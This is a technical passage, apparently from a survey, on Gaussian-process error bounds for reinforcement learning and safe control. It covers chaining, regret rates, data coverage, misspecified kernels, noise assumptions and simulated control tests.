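The constants are large. With two state and two action variables, unit noise variance and actions of length at most 1, the radius is about 1,060 for 2,000 steps and 1,350 for a million, although a typical state is only about 2 from the origin. The argument also requires a bounded kernel. With a linear kernel, f could double the state at every step, and Flynn and colleagues expect the agent would then have to use only stabilising policies.

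### Chaining

Both the radius bound and the regret bound rely on chaining, the union bounds over successively finer grids that earlier replaced L_f. The same idea bounds the expected maximum of a GP. Let X be a zero-mean GP on a bounded domain, and measure the distance between z and z′ by the standard deviation of X(z) − X(z′). For each integer k, choose a grid with resolution 2^(−k) in this distance, using as few points N_k as possible. Let z_k be the point of that grid nearest to z. Start from a grid so coarse that it has a single point z₀, and number its level 0. Then

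X(z) = X(z₀) + [X(z₁) − X(z₀)] + [X(z₂) − X(z₁)] + …

Each bracket at level k is Gaussian with standard deviation at most 2^(−k) + 2^(−(k−1)) = 3 × 2^(−k). Although z ranges over infinitely many points, level k has at most N_k N_{k−1} ≤ N_k² different brackets. The expected maximum of M zero-mean Gaussian variables with standard deviation s is at most s√(2 log M), whether or not they are independent. Applying this at each level, with M = N_k², gives

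E[ maximum of X ] ≤ 6 Σ_k 2^(−k) √(log N_k).

The sum is finite because 2^(−k) shrinks much faster than √(log N_k) grows. Under the kernel conditions above, points at Euclidean distance t are at most √(2At^α) apart in the new distance, so log N_k grows only in proportion to k.

For a ball of radius 10 in four dimensions with C = A = α = 1, k now denotes the level with resolution 2^(−k), so k = 0 is the first level after the single point. Before the factor of 6, that level contributes 3.9 to the sum and the next contributes 2.3. At k = 10, the covering formula allows about 3 × 10³⁰ grid points, but the contribution is only 0.008. The whole sum is about 8.9, so after multiplying by 6, the expected maximum is at most 53.

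To bound the model error, Flynn and colleagues keep one fine grid and use chaining between its points. At the grid points, a union bound controls the error in units of the posterior standard deviation. The remaining error, f(z) − f([z]), where [z] is the grid point for z, is itself a GP. Its standard deviation is at most √(2Aτ^α) at grid resolution τ, and by chaining, its expected maximum over the ball tends to zero as τ shrinks.

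### Regret averaged over the prior

Posterior sampling has a simple link between regret and model error. Given the data before an episode, the sampled model and the true one have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret therefore equals the expected amount by which the sampled model overstates the value of its own policy. Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν smooths the next value, so the proof bounds this amount by HR_max/ν times the sum of the next-state errors, plus a term of order H√T. Here R_max is the largest size of the reward. The total regret over T steps is of order

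H √( d Γ_T T log T ).

Γ_T in this bound can be the expected information gain from the states the agent visits, which is never larger than the maximum information gain over the ball. The constant contains 1/ν, so the bound gets worse as the dynamics become nearly deterministic.

The proof needs a uniform bound on f even though it sums errors only along visited paths. In GP-UCB, the earlier data determine the next point, so a pointwise bound is enough. Here the posterior is fixed at the start of an episode, but the state at step three depends on the unknown f at steps one and two, so the error at that state is not Gaussian given the earlier episodes. Flynn and colleagues find that *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling* overlooks this dependence.

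For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, the regret is of order T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) up to logarithms. In a simulated navigation task with d = 4, regret grew at close to the predicted rates of T^0.90 for ν = 1/2 and T^0.72 for ν = 5/2. Nobody knows whether √(Γ_T T) is the best possible rate. For one-dimensional GP bandits, the regret averaged over the prior is of order √T up to logarithms, even for kernels whose information gain grows faster than a logarithm.

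This regret is averaged over problems drawn from the prior, so a bound on it is a weaker guarantee than a uniform error bound for one fixed problem. The average can be 100 even if one problem in a hundred has regret 10,000 and the others have none. Chowdhury and Gopalan's frequentist bound for GP-UCRL holds with high probability for every model that satisfies the norm bounds, but it grows like Γ_T√T instead of √(Γ_T T). Flynn and colleagues leave open whether posterior sampling can achieve the faster rate for every fixed model. Their proof does not apply to a fixed model, because a fixed model does not have the same distribution as a posterior sample.

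## How much data does it take to make the bound small everywhere?

A valid bound can still be too wide to be useful. It allows an error of w σ_n(z), and where the agent has no data, σ_n(z) stays close to its prior value. If k(z, z) = 1 and w = 8, the allowed error there is about 8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and five steps remain, Q* is already known to lie between 0 and 5, so the bound adds no information. The bound is valid regardless of where the agent samples, but making it small everywhere requires enough data across the whole state-action space to make σ_n small at every point.

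### What nearby data do to σ_n

In their 2021 paper, Lederer and colleagues bound σ_n(z) by counting the observations near z. Suppose the kernel depends only on distance ρ, written k(ρ), and decreases with it. If m observations lie within ρ of z, then

σ_n²(z) ≤ k(0) − k(ρ)² / (k(0) + λ/m).

For a squared-exponential kernel with variance 1, lengthscale 0.5 and λ = 0.01, ten observations within 0.1 of a point give σ_n ≤ 0.20 there, and ten within 0.01 give σ_n ≤ 0.037. The formula is pessimistic because it uses only the observations inside the ball and treats them all as lying at its edge. With 10,000 observations spread evenly over the unit square, the radius that gives the smallest bound at an interior point is 0.017. That ball contains about nine observations and gives σ_n ≤ 0.048.

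This formula drives σ_n(z) to zero only if the radius ρ shrinks while the number of observations within ρ of z grows. A ball of radius ρ contains about nρ^d randomly placed observations, so ρ must shrink more slowly than n^(−1/d). For a single point z, data along a line through z would also be enough, but a uniform bound needs data near every z.

For a Matérn kernel, no amount of data elsewhere makes up for a hole. Bloor and colleagues use the inequality

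|g(z)| ≤ σ_n(z) √( ‖g‖² + Σᵢ g(zᵢ)²/λ ),

which holds for every function g in the RKHS. Let g be a smooth bump that is zero outside the hole. It vanishes at every observed point, so σ_n(z) is at least |g(z)|/‖g‖, whatever n is. Halving the radius of a small hole lowers this limit only by a factor of about 2^ν, or 5.7 for ν = 5/2. The analytic functions in a squared-exponential kernel's RKHS include no such bumps, so distant data can reduce σ_n inside a hole, but with noisy observations this can take an enormous amount of data.

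The cells that the data must reach are different from the grid in the proof, which doesn't need observations at its points. Dividing the unit cube into cells with sides of 0.1 gives 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. Increasing the number of grid points from 100 to a million adds less than 2 to w, but uniformly random sampling takes an average of about 520 observations to reach all 100 cells and about 14 million to reach all million.

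### Coverage and closure

Bloor and colleagues assume coverage with a constant p > 0 at each step of the task. Whatever happened in earlier episodes, the next state-action pair at that step must fall in any part of the region of interest with probability at least p times that part's volume. An agent can meet this condition by choosing a uniformly random action with a fixed probability ε, provided the state has a density of at least some v > 0 throughout the region. Then p is εv divided by the volume of the action space. With ε = 0.1, v = 0.5 and an action space of volume 1, p is 0.05. Because ε must not decay, about 88% of 20-step episodes at ε = 0.1 contain at least one random action, however much the agent has learned.

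The requirement on the states is harder to meet. Pazis and Parr (2013), in *PAC Optimal Exploration in Continuous Space Markov Decision Processes*, point out that random actions can be exponentially unlikely to reach some states. Suppose an agent moves forward only if its action is in the upper half of the range, and otherwise returns to the start. Random actions move it forward 20 times in a row with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million, so p is tiny unless the agent's learned policy also leads to the state 20 steps from the start.

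The second condition is closure, which means that every action from every state in the region at one step must lead to a state in the region at the next step. The error at one step includes the largest error over actions at the next states, so a single next state outside the region could contribute an unbounded error. The machine example satisfies closure because the next setting is always between 0 and 1. Gaussian disturbances violate closure on any bounded region unless something, such as a physical stop, keeps the state inside.

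Closure is easier to satisfy on a large region that includes the states following bad actions, but coverage then requires the agent to keep visiting those states. For a reactor, this could mean repeatedly running experiments with a feed rate known to be poor.

### From visits to a rate

The proof needs one property of the kernel, a smoothness exponent q. For some constant A,

k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′) ≤ A‖z − z′‖^(2q).

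The left-hand side is the prior variance of f(z) − f(z′). The exponent is 1 for the squared-exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν > 1, and ½ for the Matérn kernel with ν = ½, the roughest in common use.

Let the region be a unit cube in d dimensions, and divide it into cells with sides between x/2 and x. Each cell has volume at least (x/2)^d, so over n episodes its expected number of visits is at least

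E = n p (x/2)^d.

The next step bounds the probability that the actual number of visits, N, is at most E/2. Each visit halves 2^(−N), so under the coverage assumption its mean is at most e^(−E/2). If N ≤ E/2, then 2^(−N) is at least 2^(−E/2). By Markov's inequality, this has probability at most 2^(E/2) e^(−E/2), which is less than e^(−E/8). The argument uses only the probability of a visit given the past, so it holds even if the agent chooses actions based on earlier results. A union bound then extends the result to all cells, steps and values of n at once.

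To turn visits into a bound on σ_n, Bloor and colleagues write the posterior variance as a minimum over weights:

σ_n²(z) = min over c of ‖k(·, z) − Σ cᵢ k(·, zᵢ)‖² + λ Σ cᵢ².

Any choice of weights therefore gives an upper bound. If the cell containing z has J observations, put a weight of 1/J on each and zero on all others. These observations are within √d x of z, so the first term is at most A d^q x^(2q), and the second is λ/J. Since J is at least E/2,

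σ_n²(z) ≤ A d^q x^(2q) + 2^(d+1) λ / (p n x^d).

Smaller cells reduce the first term but contain fewer observations, which increases the second. The two terms shrink at the same rate when x = n^(−1/(2q+d)), and then

σ_n(z) ≤ C n^(−q/(2q+d)), with C² = A d^q + 2^(d+1) λ/p.

With q = 1, σ_n falls like n^(−1/4) for two variables and n^(−1/8) for six. The decay of σ_n and the one-step bound for Bellman targets together imply that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error at step h is at most n^(−q/(2q+d)) times the sum of C_j w_j over the remaining steps. This bound holds at every point of the region once n is large enough for the counting argument to apply.

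### Rates for a Matérn-5/2 kernel

The width w also changes with n. For a Matérn-5/2 kernel with uniformly bounded eigenfunctions and fixed regularisation, w grows like n^(d/(2(5+d))), up to logarithms. The error bound then shrinks like n raised to minus

1/(2+d) − d/(2(5+d)) = (10 − d²) / (2(2+d)(5+d)).

This exponent is positive only for d ≤ 3, and for d = 3 it is just 1/80. With four or more variables, the bound grows as data accumulate. If the agent instead multiplies all the noise variances by n^(d/(5+2d)), w stops growing, apart from logarithms. The exponent becomes

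(5+d) / ((2+d)(5+2d)),

which is positive in every dimension.

If a bound shrinks like n^(−ξ), halving it takes 2^(1/ξ) times as much data. The table gives these factors, ignoring logarithms.

| Variables | Fixed, q = 1 | Growing, q = 1 | Fixed, q = 5/2 | Growing, q = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 650 | 35 | 25 | 12 |
| 3 | 10²⁴ | 117 | 256 | 21 |
| 6 | Does not shrink | 5,300 | Does not shrink | 110 |

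Bloor and colleagues use q = 1, but a sharper argument gives the last two columns. The value q = 1 comes from equal weights, which treat every observation in a cell as a substitute for z. Bloor and colleagues' general definition of q also allows unequal and negative weights, including weights that reproduce all polynomials up to degree four, as in interpolation. With such weights, the smooth leading terms of the Matérn-5/2 kernel cancel, and the squared approximation error is of order x⁵ instead of x². This gives q = 5/2, and the rest of the proof still works, though with larger constants. Fixed regularisation is then enough for up to four variables, which matches the condition ν > d/2 for the self-normalised bound.

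### How long the burn-in lasts

These rates apply only after a burn-in, the number of episodes needed before the union bound can guarantee enough visits to every cell. For a task with H steps, Bloor and colleagues require

p n x^d ≥ 2^(d+3) log( 2H (2/x)^d n²/δ ).

The table shows the smallest n that satisfies this for H = 20, δ = 0.05 and q = 1. It assumes the best possible case, p = 1, where visits are uniform over the unit cube.

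| Variables | Fixed regularisation | Growing regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 1.3 million |
| 6 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 540 million |

The burn-in grows at least exponentially with d. Letting the regularisation grow shortens it because the proof then uses larger cells. The burn-in is longer when coverage is weaker. With p = 0.1, it rises from 2 million to about 330 million for two variables and fixed regularisation.

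Bloor and colleagues designed their method for tens to hundreds of experiments, which is too few for the guaranteed rate to take effect. The error bound itself holds for every n, without a burn-in, and the agent can compute σ_n from its own data instead of relying on a worst-case count.

### Learners that count cells

Several older algorithms also have guarantees that depend on the number of cells, but they limit the number of poor decisions or the reward lost to them, instead of the error at every point. For a finite task with S states and A actions, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives SAH³/ε², up to logarithms, as the amount of data needed to find a policy within ε of the best. Halving ε takes four times as much data. In a continuous space, the cells must also have sides half as long, so there are 2^d times as many. This suggests that halving ε there takes 2^(d+2) times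 as much data in total.

C-PACE, the algorithm of Pazis and Parr, estimates the value of a pair z in a discounted task from its m nearest stored transitions. To each neighbour's Bellman target it adds L_Q times the neighbour's distance from z, which is the most their values could differ. It caps each result at the largest possible value, uses that value for each missing neighbour if too few are nearby, and takes the average. A pair counts as known if its m-th nearest neighbour is within ε/L_Q. The algorithm stores only transitions from unknown pairs, so it stores at most mM transitions, where M is the covering number at radius ε/L_Q.

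Let rewards lie between 0 and R_max and values between 0 and Q_max. If every tolerance in their theorem is set to ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy is more than 7ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best one on at most

(2Q_max/ε) log(R_max/ε) (mM + log(2/δ))

steps, with m about (Q_max/ε)² log(2M/δ). Apart from logarithms, halving ε multiplies this limit by 2^(d+3). The numbers are enormous even for small problems. With two variables, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.8, L_Q = 2, δ = 0.05 and a tolerated loss of 0.5, M is about 10,000 and m about 1.6 million, so the limit on stored transitions is above ten billion. Pazis and Parr nevertheless applied C-PACE to a simulated HIV treatment problem with six dimensions. Pazis and Parr, in *Efficient PAC-Optimal Exploration in Concurrent, Continuous State MDPs with Delayed Updates*, later improved the bounds and allowed for value updates that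 take time to compute.

Old targets can also slow learners that fit a GP to Bellman targets. Grande, Walsh and How (2014), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, show that earlier methods of this kind can take exponentially many steps to find an optimal policy. In a task with one state, one action and zero reward, the n-th target moves the GP mean by only about 1/n of the difference between the two. Each new target is γ times the current estimate, so if the estimate starts too high, its error falls like n^(−(1−γ)). Halving the error takes 2^(1/(1−γ)) times as many targets, which is about 1,000 for γ = 0.9 and 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. Bloor and colleagues avoid this by recomputing all stored targets after every episode.

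Grande and colleagues' solution is delayed GP Q-learning (DGPQ), which keeps an optimistic value estimate fixed until the GP's uncertainty is low enough, then lowers the estimate and restarts the GP. They prove that DGPQ is sample efficient, meaning the number of steps with a poor policy is polynomial instead of exponential, and test it on a five-dimensional aircraft simulator. In a continuous space, Pazis and Parr define efficiency as polynomial growth in the covering number, which is itself exponential in d. Grande and colleagues also prove efficiency for GP-Rmax, which learns a model of the task. *Gaussian processes for sample efficient reinforcement learning with RMAX-like exploration* (Jung and Stone, 2012) presents an earlier algorithm in this style, which plans on a grid of states that grows exponentially with the dimension.

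Kernel-UCBVI, the algorithm of Domingues and colleagues, also learns a model. It averages the rewards and next states observed near each pair, using a smoothing radius τ, and adds a bonus that shrinks as the number of nearby observations grows. Over n episodes its regret is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

H²√(Mn) + H L_Q n τ + H³ M M_S,

where M and M_S are the covering numbers of the state-action space and the state space at radius τ. The first term comes from noise and the second from averaging over nearby pairs. The third arises because the algorithm applies its estimated transitions to a value function learned from the same data. In a finite task, this last term is a constant that soon stops mattering. Here it grows as τ shrinks, and it determines the best radius, n^(−1/(2d+1)). The regret is then of order H³ n^(2d/(2d+1)).

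No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than n^((d+1)/(d+2)) on every task with Lipschitz rewards and transitions, and some algorithms that update the Q-function directly achieve this exponent. At this rate, halving the average regret takes 2^(d+2) times as much data, the same factor as in the cell-count estimate.

| Guarantee | 2 variables | 3 variables | 6 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
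| C-PACE, number of poor steps | 32 | 64 | 512 |
| Kernel-UCBVI, average regret | 32 | 128 | 8,200 |
| Best possible under Lipschitz assumptions, average regret | 16 | 32 | 256 |

The table shows how much each required number of steps or episodes grows when the tolerated loss halves. Domingues and colleagues do not know whether Kernel-UCBVI's larger factor comes from the algorithm or the analysis. In their simulation of two rooms, Kernel-UCBVI earned more total reward over 50,000 episodes than algorithms that update the Q-function directly.

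### Good decisions without accuracy everywhere

All these algorithms explore optimistically, so they can do without full coverage. Suppose an estimate V̂ is never below V*, and the agent follows the policy π that is greedy for it. The agent's loss from state s then satisfies

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ V̂(s) − V^π(s).

The right-hand side is the sum of the estimate's errors along the path that π is expected to follow. If these errors are large, the agent visits the places where they occur and collects data that reduce them. Errors elsewhere do not affect the loss.

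Pazis and Parr use this to divide the steps into two cases. If the policy has a substantial chance of soon meeting an unknown pair, the agent is likely to learn something, and this can happen only a limited number of times before all reachable pairs are known. Otherwise, the policy stays mostly among known pairs, where the estimates are accurate enough for it to be nearly optimal. Domingues and colleagues use a similar count. At each step of the task, the agent can land far from all its previous data at most about once per cell. Each such visit adds at most H to the regret, so together they add at most H²M, and cells that the agent never visits add nothing.

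Optimism still requires a uniform bound, because an estimate that is too low anywhere could make the agent miss the best action. But the bound only has to be narrow where the agent goes. Suppose the agent knows that one temperature setting yields 0.8, and can tell from its data only that another yields between 0.1 and 0.7. It can safely ignore the second setting, even though its estimate there could be wrong by 0.3 or more.

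That estimate may be inadequate if the goal changes. For example, if the price of a by-product makes the second setting more valuable, the agent may have to explore it after all. Reward-free exploration addresses this by collecting data before the reward is known, then using the data to find a near-optimal policy for any given reward. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a data requirement of order d³H⁶/ε² for linear models, where d is the model's dimension, and notes that an earlier kernel result applied only to very smooth kernels such as the squared-exponential. Even this exploration can neglect states that every policy rarely reaches, but a uniform error bound has to be small there too. Bloor and colleagues therefore replace optimism with coverage.

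## Do the bounds hold in practice, and are they narrow enough to use?

The bounds depend on a kernel with the right lengthscale, a norm bound B or Lipschitz constant L_f, and an assumption about the noise. An engineer can rarely check any of these completely, and can't detect a wrong kernel from σ_n, which depends only on where the agent has sampled. Even when every assumption holds, the width the proof requires is often several times the width that working systems use.

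### A lengthscale that is too long

Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1.2 is a draw from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel of variance 1 and lengthscale 0.25, but the agent assumes a lengthscale of 0.5. It observes the function at 0.4 and 0.8 with noise variance 0.01, and predicts the value at 0.6. The assumed kernel value between 0.6 and each observation is 0.92, so the agent gives each observation a weight of 0.53 and computes σ_n = 0.135. The true kernel value is only 0.73. With those weights, the variance of the error is really

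1 − 4(0.53)(0.73) + 2(0.53)²(1.01 + 0.28) ≈ 0.18,

which is a standard deviation of 0.43. Two more observations, at 0 and 1.2, make the mismatch worse:

| Observations at | Computed σ_n | Actual standard deviation | Coverage of a 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.135 | 0.43 | 46% |
| 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.096 | 0.40 | 36% |

A uniform bound has some slack at any single point, but too little here to keep the failure probability within δ. With δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.001, the grid argument requires w = 4.3 on this interval. The error at 0.6 exceeds 4.3σ_n with probability 17% for two observations and 30% for four, although the theorem allows only 5% for the whole interval.

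Assuming a lengthscale that is too short is much less harmful than assuming one that is too long. If the true lengthscale is 0.5 and the agent assumes 0.25, it computes σ_n = 0.43 from the first two observations, while the actual standard deviation is 0.15. The bound is still valid, but it is almost three times as wide as it needs to be.

This suggests using the shortest plausible lengthscale, ℓ₁, and paying for the possibility that the true one is longer. The strength of a squared-exponential kernel at frequency ω is proportional to ℓ^d e^(−ℓ²ω²/2). If the true lengthscale is between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the true kernel's strength is therefore at most (ℓ₂/ℓ₁)^d times that of the assumed kernel at every frequency. The same factor limits the variance of any weighted sum of function values, including the regression error. For sampling points fixed in advance, the actual standard deviation is then at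 most

(ℓ₂/ℓ₁)^(d/2) σ_n(z),

with σ_n computed from ℓ₁. In the frequentist reading, the norm bound B grows by the same factor. If the lengthscale is known only to within a factor of two, w doubles with two variables and becomes eight times larger with six. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, avoid the need for a known range by computing a confidence region for the hyperparameters from the data.

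### Refitting the kernel to the same data

Most software chooses the lengthscale that makes the observed data most probable, then treats it as known. With few observations, the chosen lengthscale can be badly wrong. If the readings at 0.4 and 0.8 are within 0.1 of each other, their likelihood is highest for an infinitely long lengthscale, and the fitted σ_n between them is far too small. With the true lengthscale of 0.25, this happens in about one data set in fifteen.

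Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, provide evidence on how much refitting matters. They run GP-UCB and stop when a bound on its regret falls below a tolerance ε. The original bound at round t is 2w_t σ_{t−1}(z_t) + 1/t². They tighten it to

(w_t + η_t) σ_{t−1}(z_t) − (w_t − α_t) √(λ/(t + λ)) + t^(−s).

Here α_t is the width for the grid, and η_t is a one-sided width for the chosen point z_t alone, so η_t needs no union bound over the grid. A small numerical optimisation sets η_t, α_t and the grid exponent s. With four variables, δ = 0.1 and σ_{t−1}(z_t) = 0.1, the bound at round 500 falls from 2.59 to 1.80, mainly because η_t is 5.1 while w_t is 13.0.

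The experiments run the rule on random draws from a GP prior, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 50 runs per setting. A run succeeds if the best point it has found when it stops is within 0.1 of the optimum. The table gives the mean number of evaluations and the success rate for a noise standard deviation of 0.003. It includes two practical rules, one that uses the gap between upper and lower confidence bounds and one that samples functions from the posterior.

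| Variables | Hyperparameters | Regret bound | Confidence gap | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Known | 77, 100% | 10, 100% | 6, 98% |
| 2 | Refitted | 29, 94% | 6, 88% | 6, 88% |
| 6 | Known | 483, 100% | 40, 100% | 14, 96% |
| 6 | Refitted | 124, 72% | 10, 18% | 8, 20% |

Refitting makes all three rules stop too soon. With six variables, the regret-bound rule falls well short of its 95% target, and with noise of 0.005 its success rate drops to 60%. The regret-bound rule still does far better than the practical rules.

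In the rows with known hyperparameters and six variables, the regret-bound rule and the confidence-gap rule both succeed in every run, but the regret-bound rule, which has the proof, needs twelve times as many evaluations. Its 100% success rate is also less informative than it looks, because it stopped before the budget of 512 evaluations in only 12 of the 50 runs. The original bound never stopped a run in this setting, where w_t is near 15 and the bound can fall below 0.1 only if σ_{t−1}(z_t) is below about 0.0034.

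Wang and colleagues also test kernels of the wrong smoothness. The objectives are draws from a Matérn kernel with smoothness 1.25 in two variables, but the algorithm assumes 1.5 or 2.5. It therefore overestimates the smoothness, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. All 200 runs end within 0.1 of the optimum and save 22% to 56% of the evaluations. These results support the stopping rule, but they do not show that the error bound held. Nobody checked whether f stayed inside the band at every point, and GP-UCB can find a good maximum even if the band fails elsewhere. On functions that are not GP draws, the success rate ranges from 42% on the Levy function to 100% on the Rosenbrock function, both standard test functions.

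### Functions outside the kernel's space

A longer or shorter lengthscale cannot help if no function in the RKHS equals f. Suppose instead that some g in the space, with norm at most B, stays within ε of f everywhere. Each observation then has an extra error of at most ε, which may have the same sign every time. By the argument that handled the gap between a value function and its nearest center, these errors shift the estimate by at most ε√n/λ posterior standard deviations, where λ² is the regularisation as in the frequentist bounds. Hence

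|f(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ (w + ε√n/λ) σ_n(z) + ε.

The extra term does not vanish with more data. Averaged over the observed points, σ_n² equals λ²d_eff/n, where the effective dimension d_eff is the sum of κ/(κ + λ²) over the eigenvalues κ of the kernel matrix. It is roughly the number of directions that the data determine well. The misfit therefore adds about ε√d_eff to the bound at a typical observed point. In the unit-square example with 10,000 evenly spread observations, d_eff is about 24. If Q* jumps by 0.1, no continuous g can be closer to it than 0.05, so the misfit adds about 0.25 to the bound.

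Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, show that some kernels amplify the misfit much less. For inputs drawn independently from one distribution, they prove that at a fixed point z, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ ( ‖g‖ + (2R/λ)√log(4/δ) ) σ_n(z) + (Λ + 1 + o(1)) ε.

Λ is the Lebesgue constant of the regression, the largest factor by which its smoothing can increase the maximum size of a function. It is at most √d_eff if the kernel's eigenfunctions are bounded by 1. For a periodic kernel in one variable whose strength falls steadily with frequency, it is only of order log(n/λ²). Ignoring constants, with n = 10,000 and λ = 0.1, this logarithm is 14, whereas √d_eff is around 32 for a periodic Matérn kernel with ν = ½. Ordinary squared-exponential and Matérn kernels on a bounded domain are not periodic, but a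 user can make them so with a period much longer than the domain, which changes them very little where the data lie. The result covers one point at a time, so a uniform bound still requires a grid.

For agents that choose their own points, Bogunovic and Krause's 2021 guarantee contains a regret term of order nε√Γ_n. For a Matérn-5/2 kernel with two variables, the misfit's share of the average regret grows like n^0.14, so more data make the guarantee worse. Maran and Szepesvári reduce the term to nε, up to logarithms, by splitting the domain and fitting a separate regression in each part. They assume that the kernel's eigenvalues decay fast enough on small parts of the domain. An average regret of order ε is about the best one could hope for, but this result also bounds regret, not the error at every point.

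### An unknown norm or Lipschitz constant

We can use data to reject a proposed B that is too small, but not to confirm that B is large enough. With noise-free observations y, the smallest-norm function that fits them has norm √(yᵀK_n⁻¹y). Since f also fits the data, ‖f‖ is at least this large, and it may be larger if f has a sharp bump between the observations. Similarly, the steepest slope between observed points is only a lower limit on L_f.

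Engineers can often guess L_f generously, since a finer grid offsets a large value with only a logarithmic penalty. A generous B loosens the bound more because it enters w directly. Lederer and colleagues argue that the norm and the information gain have kept earlier bounds from being applied rigorously in control, where users typically replace them with heuristic constants. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, also identify the norm bound as a central obstacle and propose an algorithm whose safety depends on a Lipschitz constant instead.

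### Noise with heavier tails

For a fixed f and sampling points chosen independently of the noise, Teutsch and colleagues bound the noise-free part of the error and the noise part separately:

|f(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ B √(σ_n²(z) − λ²‖c(z)‖²) + noise term,

where c(z) again contains the weights of the observations. This helps most in unexplored regions. There σ_n is large, but the weights are small, so noise in the observations hardly affects the estimate. The noise term depends on what the user knows. Let v = 2 log(4M/δ), where M is the number of grid points, and let c_max be the largest weight in size. For one data set, and apart from a small discretisation term, their results are:

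| Known about the noise | Noise term |
|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian with scale R | √v R‖c‖ |
| At most m in size, standard deviation s | The smaller of √v m‖c‖ and √v s‖c‖ + (v/3) m c_max |
| Sub-exponential with parameters s and α | The larger of √v s‖c‖ and v α c_max |
| Standard deviation s only | √(e^(v/2)/2) s‖c‖ |

Sub-exponential noise satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition only for |η| < 1/α, so its tails can be heavier. On the unit square with τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, √v is 5.1 and v is 26. The heavier tail widens the bound only slightly where many observations share the weight. If m observations each have weight 1/m, then ‖c‖ is 1/√m and c_max is 1/m, so with s = α the tail stops mattering after 26 observations. If only the standard deviation is known, the multiplier again grows like √M.

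Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe's 2021 bound uses the same split but avoids the grid. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the noise contributes at most ‖c‖ times the length of the whole noise vector. For independent sub-Gaussian noise, this length is at most

R √( n + 2√(n log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ) )

with probability 1 − δ. Every quantity except R and B is easy to compute, but the multiplier grows like √n. For δ = 0.001 it is 6.4 with ten observations and 34 with a thousand.

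Teutsch and colleagues compare the bounds on domains with up to three variables and sides of length 10, using B = 5, δ = 0.001, up to 1,000 random observations and 100 repetitions. Their bound is narrower than the self-normalised one in every setting, and its advantage grows with the number of variables. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe's bound is up to 7.5% narrower on average when data are scarce, but soon becomes wider. The comparison favours the two split bounds because they apply only to points chosen independently of the noise, while the self-normalised bound also covers points chosen using past observations, which in general requires a √Γ_n factor.

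### Two tests in control

Teutsch and colleagues also use the bounds to keep a simulated system safe. Its next state is 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), where x is the current state, u is the control input, and f(x) = e^(−x²) sin(10x) is the function the controller must learn. The next state must be at least 0.05x, and u must lie between −2.05 and 2.05. The controller replaces f(x) with its lower bound, μ_n(x) minus the error bound, and then looks for the input that minimizes the square of the next state plus u² while satisfying both constraints. After each of 1,000 learning steps, they test 1,000 states between −2 and 2. The success rate is the share of these states for which a permitted input exists.

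With sub-Gaussian noise and δ = 0.001, the self-normalised bound has the lowest success rate. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe's bound is ahead of their own by less than 1.1% in the early steps, but theirs soon takes the lead. After 1,000 steps it permits control in the most states, at a cost close to that of a controller that knows f exactly. Skewed chi-squared noise separates the bounds much more sharply:

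| Bound | Extra knowledge needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-exponential | Tail parameters | 71.6% at the end |
| Truncated observations | Size of f below 2 | 0% after 50 observations |
| Variance only | None | 0% throughout |
| Earlier bound for heavy tails | Size of f below 2 | 0% throughout |

A valid bound can thus be too wide to allow any action. But the test does not measure how often a constraint is violated, so it provides evidence about the bound's width but not its validity.

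The controller also assumes a norm bound that is too small, B = 1, with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/0.005). The squared norm of f is at least the integral of f² divided by the integral of the kernel, or 0.627/0.125 = 5.0, and the exact norm is about 2.4. Restricting the domain does not lower the norm for this kernel, because an analytic function's values on an interval determine its extension. The guarantee with δ = 0.001 therefore does not apply to the f in the test. Setting B = 2.4 would make the missing-data part of each split bound 2.4 times larger and reduce the number of states with a permitted input.

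Lederer and colleagues apply the grid bound to a simulated robot arm with two joints. Its state has two angles and two velocities, each between −π and π. The 81 training points lie between −1 and 1 in every variable, a region covering about 1% of the domain. With δ = 0.01 and τ = 10⁻⁸, their formula gives w = 13, so the band is extremely wide away from the data. The arm still follows its target path and stays within the computed region, partly because strong feedback corrects model errors.

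The paper's limit on the tracking error is the model error bound divided by k√(c² + 1), where k = 7 is the feedback gain and c = 1 weights the position error relative to the velocity error. This limit is too small. If the model is wrong by a constant 1, the joint settles 1/(kc) = 0.14 away from its target, but the formula gives 0.10. The slack in w probably covers the difference in the simulation. The guarantee also assumes that the arm's dynamics are drawn from the prior, and one simulated path can't test that assumption.

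### Small fixed widths

Many systems set w to a fixed number such as 2 or 3, so the proof no longer applies, even if the kernel is exactly right. If the GP is correct, a bound with w = 3 fails at a single point with probability 0.27%. Over 1,000 points with independent errors, the probability of at least one failure is 93%. Neighbouring errors are correlated, so the real probability is lower, but no theorem gives its value. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues find that implementations of SafeOpt, a widely used family of safe optimisation algorithms, typically use heuristic widths that invalidate their safety guarantees.

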